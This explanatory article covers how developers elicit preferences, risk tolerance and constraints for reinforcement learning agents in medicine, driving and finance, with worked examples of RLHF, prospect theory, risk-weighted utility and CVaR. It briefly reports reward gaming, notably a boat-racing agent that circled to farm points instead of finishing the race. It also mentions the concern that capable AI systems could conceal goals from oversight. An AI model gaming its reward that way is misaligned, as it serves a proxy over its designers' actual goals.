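# Eliciting human preferences and risk tolerance for reinforcement learning agents in high-stakes domains

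## Background: how reinforcement learning agents are given goals by people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The people who build the agent give it a goal by deciding what earns reward. This decision may look easy if the task is a game with a score, but if the agent treats patients, drives a car or invests savings, someone first has to find out what the affected people, or stakeholders, want, how much risk they will accept and what they would never allow. Researchers call this elicitation. Someone then has to turn the answers into a form that a training algorithm can use.

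### The vocabulary, with a treatment agent

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), adjusting both as the patient's condition changes. Researchers usually model this as a reinforcement learning problem with one decision every four hours (Sun and Tang, 2025, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*).

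At each decision, the agent has a *state*, which is a numerical summary of the patient. A neural network computes it from the treatment so far and 38 recorded features, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The agent then picks an *action*, here one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. A *trajectory* is one patient's sequence of states and actions until discharge, death or the end of the record. Sun and Tang's trajectories last up to 80 hours, or 20 decisions. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. In their setup, the reward is zero at every step except the last, where survival earns 100, so the return is 100 if the patient lives and zero if the patient dies.

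The agent is trained to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the patients it might treat. With this reward, an expected return of 85 means that 85% of patients survive. Most algorithms also discount later rewards slightly. During training, Sun and Tang multiply a reward by 0.99 for each step it is delayed, so survival at the end of a 20-step trajectory counts for about 83 points at the start.

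Even the four-hour time step is a human choice, which most later work adopted from a well-known 2018 study. When Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, the one- and two-hour versions produced the best and most stable policies.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

A reward for survival is clear, but it leaves out nearly everything else a patient cares about. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, point out that it treats two survivors as equals even though their complications and recovery may differ greatly. The obvious remedy is to add terms to the reward. The standard designs used as baselines in *medR* (2026) include one that gives +100 for survival and −100 for death, and another that gives points at each step for changes in an organ failure score.

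Each term added to a reward function sets a tradeoff with the others. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* describes an agent that manages blood pressure during surgery. Its designers gave it +15 if the patient had no acute kidney injury in the following three days, −15 if the patient did, and −1.75 for every step spent with low blood pressure. The two kidney outcomes differ by 30 points, so (ignoring any discounting) about 17 steps of low pressure weigh as much as one kidney injury. The agent will act on this tradeoff whether a surgeon would find it sensible or absurd.

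Reward functions for driving are also hard to design. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write that what matters in a drive includes progress, collisions, obeying the law, fuel use, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. How much each should count depends on whom one asks, and may vary by region. Knox and colleagues also found no research on how to measure whether one reward function fits stakeholders' interests better than another. Much of what matters about a drive becomes clear only at its end, so designers are tempted to reward habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Of the 19 publications Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 rewarded such habits.

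An agent rewarded for a stand-in optimises the stand-in, even when that doesn't serve the real goal. The best-known example is a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players earned points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more, on average, than human players.

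### Learning the reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither write down as a formula nor demonstrate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer therefore asks people to judge behaviour and fits the reward to their judgements. Research on learning from human ratings is older, but the modern method, which applies deep neural networks to complex tasks, began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

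Their procedure has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. (The person may also call them equal or decline to compare them.)
2. Fit a reward model. A neural network learns to score behaviour so that the clips people chose come out ahead.
3. Train the policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most predicted reward.

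The steps run side by side, so people keep judging new clips as the policy improves. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. On their benchmark tasks, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. When the researchers gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, because the reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

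To get from choices to scores, the second step needs an assumption about how a person's preferences produce answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two pieces of behaviour, each the sum of its predicted rewards. If the scores are equal, the chance that the person picks A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and with a three-point lead it is about 95%. Fitting adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible, usually by minimizing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the model gave A a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B.

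Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. A learned score of zero therefore does not mark a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. A one-point lead for A reflects how reliably people choose A, which may not match how much better A is for the person who has to live with it.

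Tan and colleagues applied the same approach to sepsis, using records of 25,370 intensive-care stays divided into four-hour steps. They had a language model grade each patient's course from 1 to 5 from the discharge summary, paired the courses, treated the higher-graded one in each pair as preferred, and fitted a reward to these preferences. In retrospective tests, the policies trained on this reward were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was about the same as with outcome-based rewards. Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries as a check. No patient took part in the grading, so the reward captures, at best, the doctors' view of a good recovery as interpreted by a language model.

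Most RLHF today is used to train language models. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* was an early case, in which people compared summaries of the same text, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the technique famous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes training a reward model and then a policy as central to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Lambert, in the November 2026 version of his book, treats RLHF as one component of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. Developers now combine it with example answers to imitate, rewards that a program can check (such as for a correct solution to a mathematics problem), and distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. People still supply some of the judgements. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5,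 crowd workers help to improve the company's models by selecting preferred responses, among other tasks, while post-training as a whole aims at values set out in a written constitution.

In the standard setup for training language models on human preferences, a trajectory is one prompt and one response. A treatment agent makes a series of decisions, and its choice at noon affects the patient's condition at four o'clock. The training algorithm therefore has to divide a judgement about the whole course of treatment among all the decisions in it.

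### What makes a domain high-stakes

The essay *low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour over a long period matters, and the developer has time to notice mistakes, collect more data and retrain before anything irreversible happens. A film recommender roughly fits this description. A high-stakes domain typically departs from it in four ways.

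A single decision can do severe or permanent harm. Liaw (2025) observes in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory of sequential decision-making assumes every error is recoverable, and that algorithms that explore aggressively may cause irreparable damage when this assumption fails.

The worst outcomes are also rare, so people may never give feedback on them. If a policy causes a catastrophe in one trajectory out of 10,000 and people compare 500 randomly drawn pairs, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 trajectories contains a catastrophe. In that case, the reward model has to extrapolate how people would judge a catastrophe from their judgments of ordinary outcomes.

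Agents in high-stakes domains have little freedom to experiment. Christiano and colleagues' robot could fall over any number of times in simulation. Sun and Tang consider it infeasible to try out new treatments on patients and train only on records of what clinicians did. Their algorithm excludes any action clinicians were unlikely to take in the patient's state.

Finally, the agent decides on behalf of others, who may not have chosen it or even know about it. An average can hide harm to some of them. Out of every hundred patients, a policy might save eight who would otherwise have died and kill three who would otherwise have lived. Expected survival would rise by five percentage points, so a reward based on survival would count the policy as an improvement. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes measuring such harm separately, with one metric for how often people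 end up worse off than they would have been and another for how much they lose.

Medicine has all four features. In driving, simulators make experiments cheaper, but crashes are rare and pedestrians have no say in the policy. In finance, price data is plentiful but includes few crashes, and a retired client cannot earn back lost savings. Language models also become high-stakes systems when people give them access to things such as payments, patient files or a company's servers. Anthropic describes AI systems in high-stakes settings as those that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and conceal it from oversight. Two of these three conditions concern how people use the model, so the same model is a low-stakes system when it summarises a newspaper article.

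### Preferences, risk attitude and constraints

In a high-stakes domain, there are three separate things to elicit from people. *Preferences over outcomes* are which results people want and how strongly they want them. A *risk attitude* is how a person weighs the spread of possible results, especially the bad ones, against the average. A *constraint* is a limit that the agent must respect however much reward it forgoes by doing so. Measuring preferences over outcomes, however carefully, does not reveal the other two.

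In a simplified example, a treatment agent can give a patient one of two doses. The standard dose guarantees survival, but with lasting kidney damage. A higher dose gives an 85% chance of full recovery and a 15% chance of death. Two patients facing this choice believe these odds, and both rate survival with kidney damage at 80 on a scale from 0 (death) to 100 (full recovery). The higher dose therefore averages 85, compared with 80 for the standard dose. The first patient takes the higher dose, but the second refuses it because a 15% chance of dying is too much to accept for that gain. Both have the facts right and have reported their preferences accurately, but they differ in risk tolerance, the largest chance of a given harm that a person accepts for a given benefit. Someone who goes strictly by the average would accept up to a 20% chance of death here, while the second patient might stop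 at 5%.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, make the same argument with two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree on the merits of two restaurants and on the chance of getting a table at the better one, but choose differently. They also consider the objection that Kate must value the reliable restaurant more than Nate does, which would make her caution part of her preferences. A developer could represent her caution that way, but would still have to ask about risk, because Kate and Nate would answer any question about sure outcomes the same way and the valuations would have to come from questions about gambles.

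An agent trained to maximise expected return has a risk attitude even before that question is answered. It chooses actions by their average reward and is indifferent to the spread. If the 0, 80 and 100 above were its rewards, it would give both patients the higher dose.

A hospital might also forbid anyone to exceed a certain dose when the patient cannot consent. If both patients are unconscious and the higher dose is over the limit, both get the standard dose, including the one who would have taken the gamble. Knowing the patients' valuations and attitudes to risk would not have revealed this rule, which comes from the hospital and protects other things, such as consent.

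Developers often write such rules into the reward as penalties, so an agent can still gain by breaking one. The sepsis agent in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gets +15 for survival, −15 for death and −10 for violating a treatment guideline. Ignoring the smaller step-by-step rewards and the final rescaling and capping of the total, one violation increases the agent's expected reward whenever it raises the chance of survival by more than about 33 percentage points. That may be reasonable for a guideline that allows exceptions, but a hospital that meant the rule to hold without exception would need to impose it as a constraint.

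## How a risk attitude is written as a formula

To compare two actions, an agent has to reduce the possible outcomes of each to a single number. One way is to average them. Economists, philosophers and finance researchers have proposed others, and they disagree about what caution consists of. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that gives 8 good years for certain and one that gives 10 good years with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1. The second treatment averages 9 years, so an agent that maximises expected years chooses it.

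### Expected utility

Expected utility theory leaves the probabilities alone and bends the scale of outcomes. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. A lottery $L$ with outcomes $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ is then worth

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

If each extra year adds less utility than the one before, the function is concave, and the person prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same average. The square root, a simple concave function, gives the sure treatment √8 = 2.83 and the gamble 0.9 × √10 = 2.85, so the gamble is still slightly better. The cube root is slightly more concave and reverses the choice, giving the sure treatment 2.00 and the gamble 1.94.

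In reinforcement learning, the utility function has to be applied to the return. If an agent earns one point for each year the patient survives and maximises the expected total, it maximises average survival time, however concave the patient's utility function is.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a person must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness) and must rank them without cycles (transitivity). If one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as it (continuity). Questionnaires that look for an indifference point rely on continuity. Most of the arguments are about the last axiom, independence, which requires that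 someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.

### Two tests that expected utility fails

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that break independence. Most people take a sure 1 million dollars over a lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also take a 10% chance of 5 million over an 11% chance of 1 million. No utility function allows both. If nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies

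$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$$

and the second implies exactly the opposite.

Professional investors violate independence too. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers two problems, each a choice between two bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. If the change was below 30 points, both bets paid $25,000 in the first problem and nothing in the second. The problems were otherwise identical, so independence requires the same choice in both, but 53% of the managers chose the safer bet in the first and the riskier bet in the second.

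A second test concerns the size of the stakes. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, considers a person who always turns down a 50–50 bet to lose 10 dollars or gain 11, however rich she is. If the curve of her utility explains this, the next 11 dollars are worth no more to her than the last 10. The value of an extra dollar must then fall to at most 10/11 of what it was over a span of 21 dollars. Because she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the same fall repeats with each further 21 dollars. By the time she is 900 dollars richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 2% of what it was. Rabin's theorem shows that she must also refuse a 50–50 bet to lose 100 dollars or gain any sum at all.

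Nobody is that cautious, so the curve cannot explain why people refuse small bets. Rabin accepts that it explains much of their caution about large ones. The argument assumes that people attach utility to their total wealth, and it fails if they attach it to gains and losses. Still, a developer could not use a utility curve fitted to 10-dollar bets to manage a pension. Even one person's curve may not be stable. Peters (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, fitted utility functions to people's choices in settings where gains and losses add up and in settings where they compound. The functions shifted between the two, roughly as they should if people want their wealth to grow as fast as possible.

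A defender of expected utility can accept all of this and still hold that the theory describes how people should choose. The article on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* series treats it this way, although classical economists often use it to describe how people do choose. If the theory is about how people should choose, their violations don't refute it, just as their mistakes in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic. The defender can add that people who break the axioms may turn down free information or make plans that they later abandon.

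Some defenders go further and argue that the Allais choices never broke the axioms. In their view, someone who gives up a sure million and wins nothing also feels regret, which makes the outcome worse than winning nothing when no sure million was on offer. This is psychologically plausible, but if a theorist may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the theory no longer rules anything out and is of little use to a developer.

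### Cumulative prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out to describe what people do. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often the status quo. Losses count for more than gains of the same size. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for rare events and too low for likely ones. The 1992 version uses these two functions:

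$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses} \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Tversky and Kahneman based all these values on the median results from 25 graduate students, who chose between money gambles and sure amounts. Applying them to years of life is only an illustration.

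The theory is called cumulative because $w$ applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given result. The weight of a gain is $w$ of the chance of a result at least as good, minus $w$ of the chance of a strictly better one. For losses, the weights are calculated the same way, but starting from the worst result. If the patient's reference point is zero years, every outcome is a gain. The weight on ten years is $w(0.9)$ = 0.712, so the gamble is worth 0.712 × 10^0.88 = 5.40. The sure treatment is worth 8^0.88 = 6.23, so the patient prefers it. With the true probability of 0.9 in place of the decision weight, the gamble would be worth 6.83 and the patient would prefer it instead.

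Moving the reference point can reverse the choice. Suppose the patient had been counting on ten years. The sure treatment is now a loss of two years, worth −4.14. The gamble is now a 10% chance of losing ten years. That chance has a decision weight of 0.170, so the gamble is worth 0.170 × −17.07 = −2.90. The patient now prefers the gamble, although both treatments are the same as before. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment in which a change of wording alone reversed the majority's choice. People chose between two programmes against an epidemic expected to kill 600. 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone when the options were described in lives saved, but 78% preferred the gamble when the same options were described in deaths.

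The theory is least reliable for very small probabilities, where a safety engineer would most like to use it. Tversky and Kahneman report that their weighting function fits well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. If we extrapolate the formula to a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it gives a weight about 17 times that probability. The median parameter values also fail to reproduce the original Allais choices, because they make the lottery worth about one and a half times as much as the sure million. A more curved value function would give the usual preference for the sure million.

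### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak uses similar mathematics to argue that caution of this kind can be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates the view with two coffee drinkers, who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility has to explain both choices with the same kind of curve. Buchak gives the second drinker a straight utility function and adds a risk function $r$. With the outcomes ordered from worst to best,

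$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big]$$

The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, and adds the value of each possible improvement multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of getting that improvement. If $r(p) = p$, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has a convex risk function such as $r(p) = p^2$, which gives less weight to uncertain improvements. For a patient who values every year equally, the gamble is then worth 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 years, slightly more than the sure 8. With $r(p) = p^3$, it is worth 7.29 years, and the patient would prefer the sure 8.

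Under a square-root utility function, the gamble is also worth 8.1 sure years. The two formulas agree on every gamble between one prize and nothing, because both give $p^2x$. An interviewer who asks only about such gambles cannot tell whether a patient gets less out of each extra year or cares more about the worse cases. The interviewer can distinguish the two by asking about a gamble whose bad outcome is five years instead of none. That gamble is worth 9.4 sure years to the patient with the square-root utility and 9.05 to the one with the risk function, so if the alternative were 9.2 sure years, the first would take the gamble and the second would take the sure years.

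A square-root utility for money combined with $r(p) = p^2$ also accounts for both of the usual choices in the Allais problem. The sure million is worth 1, more than the lottery's 0.992, and the 10% chance of 5 million is worth 0.022, more than the 0.012 for the 11% chance of 1 million.

### Coherent risk measures and CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is popular in finance and robotics, is the average result over the worst fraction α of cases. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives the version for reinforcement learning, where the agent looks for the policy with the best average over the worst fraction α of its trajectories.

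For the patient's gamble with α = 0.2, the worst fifth of cases consists of the 10% who get no years and an equal number who get ten, so the CVaR is 5 years. For any α of at least 0.1,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{0.1 \times 0 + (\alpha - 0.1) \times 10}{\alpha} = 10 - \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The sure treatment has a CVaR of 8 whatever α is. The gamble's CVaR is also 8 at α = 0.5, and it is lower for any smaller α. If α is 0.1 or less, the gamble's CVaR is zero even if the lucky 90% would live another century, so a patient with that attitude would prefer a single certain year to the gamble.

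CVaR is the best-known coherent risk measure. Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed the four axioms of coherence in 1999. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, state them for a risk measure ρ that turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a number:

- Monotonicity: if $Z$ never costs more than $Z'$, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
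- Translation invariance: adding a fixed cost $a$ raises the risk by exactly $a$.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by the same factor multiplies the risk by that factor.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so holding two risks together is no worse than holding them apart.

Gagne and Dayan (2021) point out in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* that the last axiom rules out value at risk, an older measure equal to the threshold at which the worst α of cases begins. Take two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100 dollars. At α = 5%, each loan has a value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%, so the pair has a value at risk of 100 dollars, as though diversifying had added risk. CVaR is 80 dollars for each loan and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

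The axioms are better suited to financial portfolios than to decisions about patients. Homogeneity, for example, implies that people are no more cautious about a month's income than about a day's, but in a study of farmers in India that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, risk aversion rose with the stakes.

The table converts each result into the number of guaranteed years that is exactly as good as the gamble. The patient should gamble if this number is above 8.

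| Formula | Setting | Certain years as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 9.0 |
| Expected utility | square root | 8.1 |
| Expected utility | cube root | 7.3 |
| Prospect theory | reference point 0 years | 6.8 |
| Prospect theory | reference point 8 years | 7.6 |
| Prospect theory | reference point 10 years | 8.7 |
| Risk-weighted utility | $r(p) = p^2$, years valued equally | 8.1 |
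| CVaR | α = 0.5 | 8.0 |
| CVaR | α = 0.2 | 5.0 |

The formula's parameter value matters at least as much as the choice of formula. For example, readers who know that an agent uses CVaR can tell very little about its risk attitude unless they also know α.

### When the odds themselves are unknown

So far the patient has known that the chance of getting no years is 10%. Often nobody knows the odds, and people dislike this apart from any dislike of risk. Daniel Ellsberg showed this in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. When red wins 10 dollars, most people want to draw from the first urn, which suggests they think the second has fewer red balls. When black wins, they still want the first urn, which suggests they think the second has fewer black balls. The second urn cannot have fewer of both, because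 each urn holds 100 balls. Changing the utility function cannot explain these choices, because the only outcomes are 10 dollars and nothing. People are avoiding ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown, as opposed to risk, where they are known.

Coherent risk measures treat concern about bad outcomes and doubt about the stated odds alike. Artzner and colleagues proved that every coherent risk measure equals the largest average loss across some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each case by at most 1/α. With α = 0.5, the chance of getting no years can double from 10% to 20%, which lowers the gamble's average to 8 years. A patient who believes the stated odds but cares only about the worst half of cases makes the same choice as one who cares only about the average but suspects that the true risk is 20%.

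Singh and colleagues count this as an advantage because one model covers both attitudes. But it can also mislead an agent that treats patients. A larger clinical trial might persuade the suspicious patient to take the gamble but would not change the other patient's mind, and the agent cannot tell from their choices alone which patient needs better evidence.

### Which formula should an agent follow on someone's behalf?

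Clatterbuck and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Johanna Thoma three possible answers to the question of which risk attitude an agent should use when it acts for someone. The agent might defer to that person's attitude. It might have to adopt an attitude set by an outside standard, such as expected utility theory. Or it might be free to use any attitude within reasonable limits, as doctors and financial advisers often are.

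Whether an agent should defer to a person's caution depends largely on why the person is cautious. Suppose an adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's savings on a risky bet and wins. If the client was cautious only to end up with enough money, they have lost nothing of value. That leaves room for an agent to take more risk than its client would, particularly since a person who plays safe with every investment may well end up with a small pension. But if the client minds being exposed to ruin, the adviser harmed them even though the bet paid off, which favours deference.

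An agent can defer to people's preferences without copying their choices. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, train a simulated robot to maximise prospect-theory value because people pay attention to rare events, but they concede that imitating people, who have known shortcomings, may be only an intermediate step. If a patient gambles after being promised ten years of life but plays safe otherwise, an agent that copied those choices would prescribe according to how somebody had worded the prognosis.

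It is more defensible to use a descriptive theory to interpret people's answers and a normative one to choose actions. A wrong model of how people choose distorts what a developer learns about their goals, as Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found with simulated users in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*. Choosing actions is harder, because someone has to decide which parts of a person's choices are mistakes. Sensitivity to wording is easy to discard, but other cases are less clear. Suppose a patient gives a 90% chance of living ten years a weight of only 0.71. Under prospect theory this is a distorted probability that the agent should correct, while under Buchak's theory it reflects a risk function of about $p^{3.2}$, a reasonable attitude that the agent should respect. No formula can determine which reading is right, but it would at least help to explain the odds again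 and ask whether the patient still makes the same choice.

### The whole trajectory or every step

When an agent acts repeatedly, its designer must also choose where to apply the formula. The static approach applies CVaR once, to the return of the whole trajectory. Its main drawback, according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), is that it is not time-consistent, meaning that a plan that was best at the start can look wrong halfway through.

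Gagne and Dayan give an example with α = 0.1. An agent makes a first move that earns 2 points with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second decision. There it can take 0 points for certain, or gamble on 1 point with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Seen from the start, the second decision makes up exactly the worst tenth of cases. Planning to play safe there gives a CVaR of 0. Planning to gamble gives

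$$\frac{0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-2)}{0.1} = 0.7$$

so the agent plans to gamble. If it reaches the second decision and applies the same α = 0.1 to what is left, the gamble has a CVaR of −2 and the safe option 0. It drops its plan.

The agent can avoid this by keeping to its original plan, which *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) calls the precommitted approach. In effect, α changes along the way. Here it rises from 0.1 to 1, because the agent is already in the worst tenth of cases and only has to average over them. This keeps the agent consistent, but it also means the agent stops being cautious on behalf of a patient who has had bad luck. A doctor who first looks in at that point may find its choice reckless.

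The nested approach applies CVaR at every step to the risk-adjusted value of what follows. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives two reasons for using it. The best policy at the start remains the best later on, a property called time consistency, and the agent can compute that policy backwards from the last step by dynamic programming, the standard method for sequential decisions. A static measure generally has no dynamic programming equation. But time consistency is a weaker reason to use the nested approach than it sounds, because it depends on which risk measures the agent applies later. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that, under one assumption, one can construct measures for the later stages that make a given policy time-consistent.

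Nested CVaR becomes more cautious as the number of decisions grows, because it applies the risk adjustment at every step. Suppose a patient's treatment involves 20 decisions, as in the longest sepsis trajectories, and each independently adds one or zero points with equal probability. The average total is 10. Static CVaR with α = 0.5 is the average of the worse half of totals, which is 8.2. Nested CVaR with the same α is 0, because it averages only the worse half of outcomes at each step, where the decision adds nothing. The probability of an actual total of 0 is about one in a million.

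People can be inconsistent in a similar way. Rabin describes how a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson refused a single 50–50 bet to lose 100 dollars or gain 200. A hundred such bets have an expected gain of 5,000 dollars and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of any loss, so almost everyone would want them. Yet someone who judged the bets one at a time could turn down all hundred. A patient who says that the worst tenth of outcomes matters most is probably thinking of how the whole illness might end, which calls for the static measure. If a developer instead applies that tenth at each four-hour step, the agent will be far more cautious than the patient asked.

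## Collecting preference feedback and fitting a reward to it

Every formula for risk starts from outcomes that already have values, and a developer has to get those values from people. Asking for them as numbers works badly. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander so that the reward matched an expert's preferences. Five of them received only one kind of feedback, the return their weights gave to each sample landing. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final versions touched down on the target pad in 20% of attempts. The expert had expressed the same preferences by picking the better clip in each of 148 pairs.

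### Formats of feedback

Developers most often ask people to compare trajectories. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person sees two clips of an off-road robot, picks one and ticks the reasons, such as a shorter path or a safe distance from obstacles. The start, goal and obstacles are the same in both clips, so the choice must be about how the robot drives. The survey in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) asks people to compare examples of self-driving and report their confidence and their reason. The answers avoid words such as "left" and "first" in case they nudge people towards one side.

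A person can compare two short clips in a few seconds, but comparing two stays in intensive care takes far longer. A trajectory also shows only one of the possible outcomes. A car that runs a red light at an empty intersection just looks fast, so a person who compares single trajectories may never notice the risk.

Milani, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, propose asking people to compare whole policies instead. Each policy is a decision tree, a flowchart of tests that ends in an action. The person sees two trees, described by features such as the reward they earn and how many tests they contain, and picks one. Comparing whole policies suits properties that no single trajectory has, such as fairness, which is usually measured as an average over many cases. A description could also state how often a policy leads to a death, so that the person could judge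 that risk directly. However, people who see only a description can't object to a single bad moment or give a view on anything the description leaves out. The method also has to generate new policies between questions, which took about five minutes for every 20 questions in the researchers' tests.

With ratings, the person sees one item at a time and gives it a number. Rating three items is enough to order all three pairs among them, but one person's 7 may be another's 5. A developer can avoid this problem by converting each person's ratings into comparisons, but this discards how far apart the ratings were. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) asks passengers no questions. It averages a score for the passenger's emotions over each trip and assumes that the passenger prefers the trip with the higher average, so nobody has to recall and compare two whole trips. So far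 the method has been tested only on simulated passengers. With real ones, it would give a high score to a trip that included a near miss if the passenger was content and didn't notice the danger.

Demonstrations record what people do. For *PersonaDrive* (2026), 15 people drove 55 routes in a simulator, each repeating their own routes three times under instructions about driving style. The 29,777 saved frames, a quarter of a second apart, amount to about two hours of driving. A demonstration captures details that a driver can't put into words, but it doesn't show which alternatives the driver considered and rejected. People also may not want to be driven the way they drive. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect people to want an automated car to drive much as they do, but demonstrations alone cannot test that.

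People can also correct an agent while it works. Participants in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) drove in a simulator with an assistance system and changed its speed, using the pedals or the speed setting, whenever they wanted. Each person's session took an hour. Corrections are useful because they come at the exact moment something bothers the driver. A lack of correction is harder to interpret, because the driver may have approved, failed to notice a problem, or not thought it worth correcting. Some mistakes, such as giving a fatal dose, can't be corrected afterward.

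Written assessments can include reasons, as well as points that nobody thought to ask about. Hospitals already write them, so collecting them may take no extra work. But they are hard to turn into numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that even "drive a bit faster" has no precise meaning, and that different models will carry it out differently.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Experts have little time, so developers try to ask only questions whose answers will improve the reward model. A common method is to train several reward models on different samples of the answers so far, then ask experts to compare the pair of options on which the models' predictions differ most. If one model gives option A a 90% chance of being chosen and another gives it 20%, the answer will be evidence against one of them. If all the models give A a 50% chance, one more answer will change them little.

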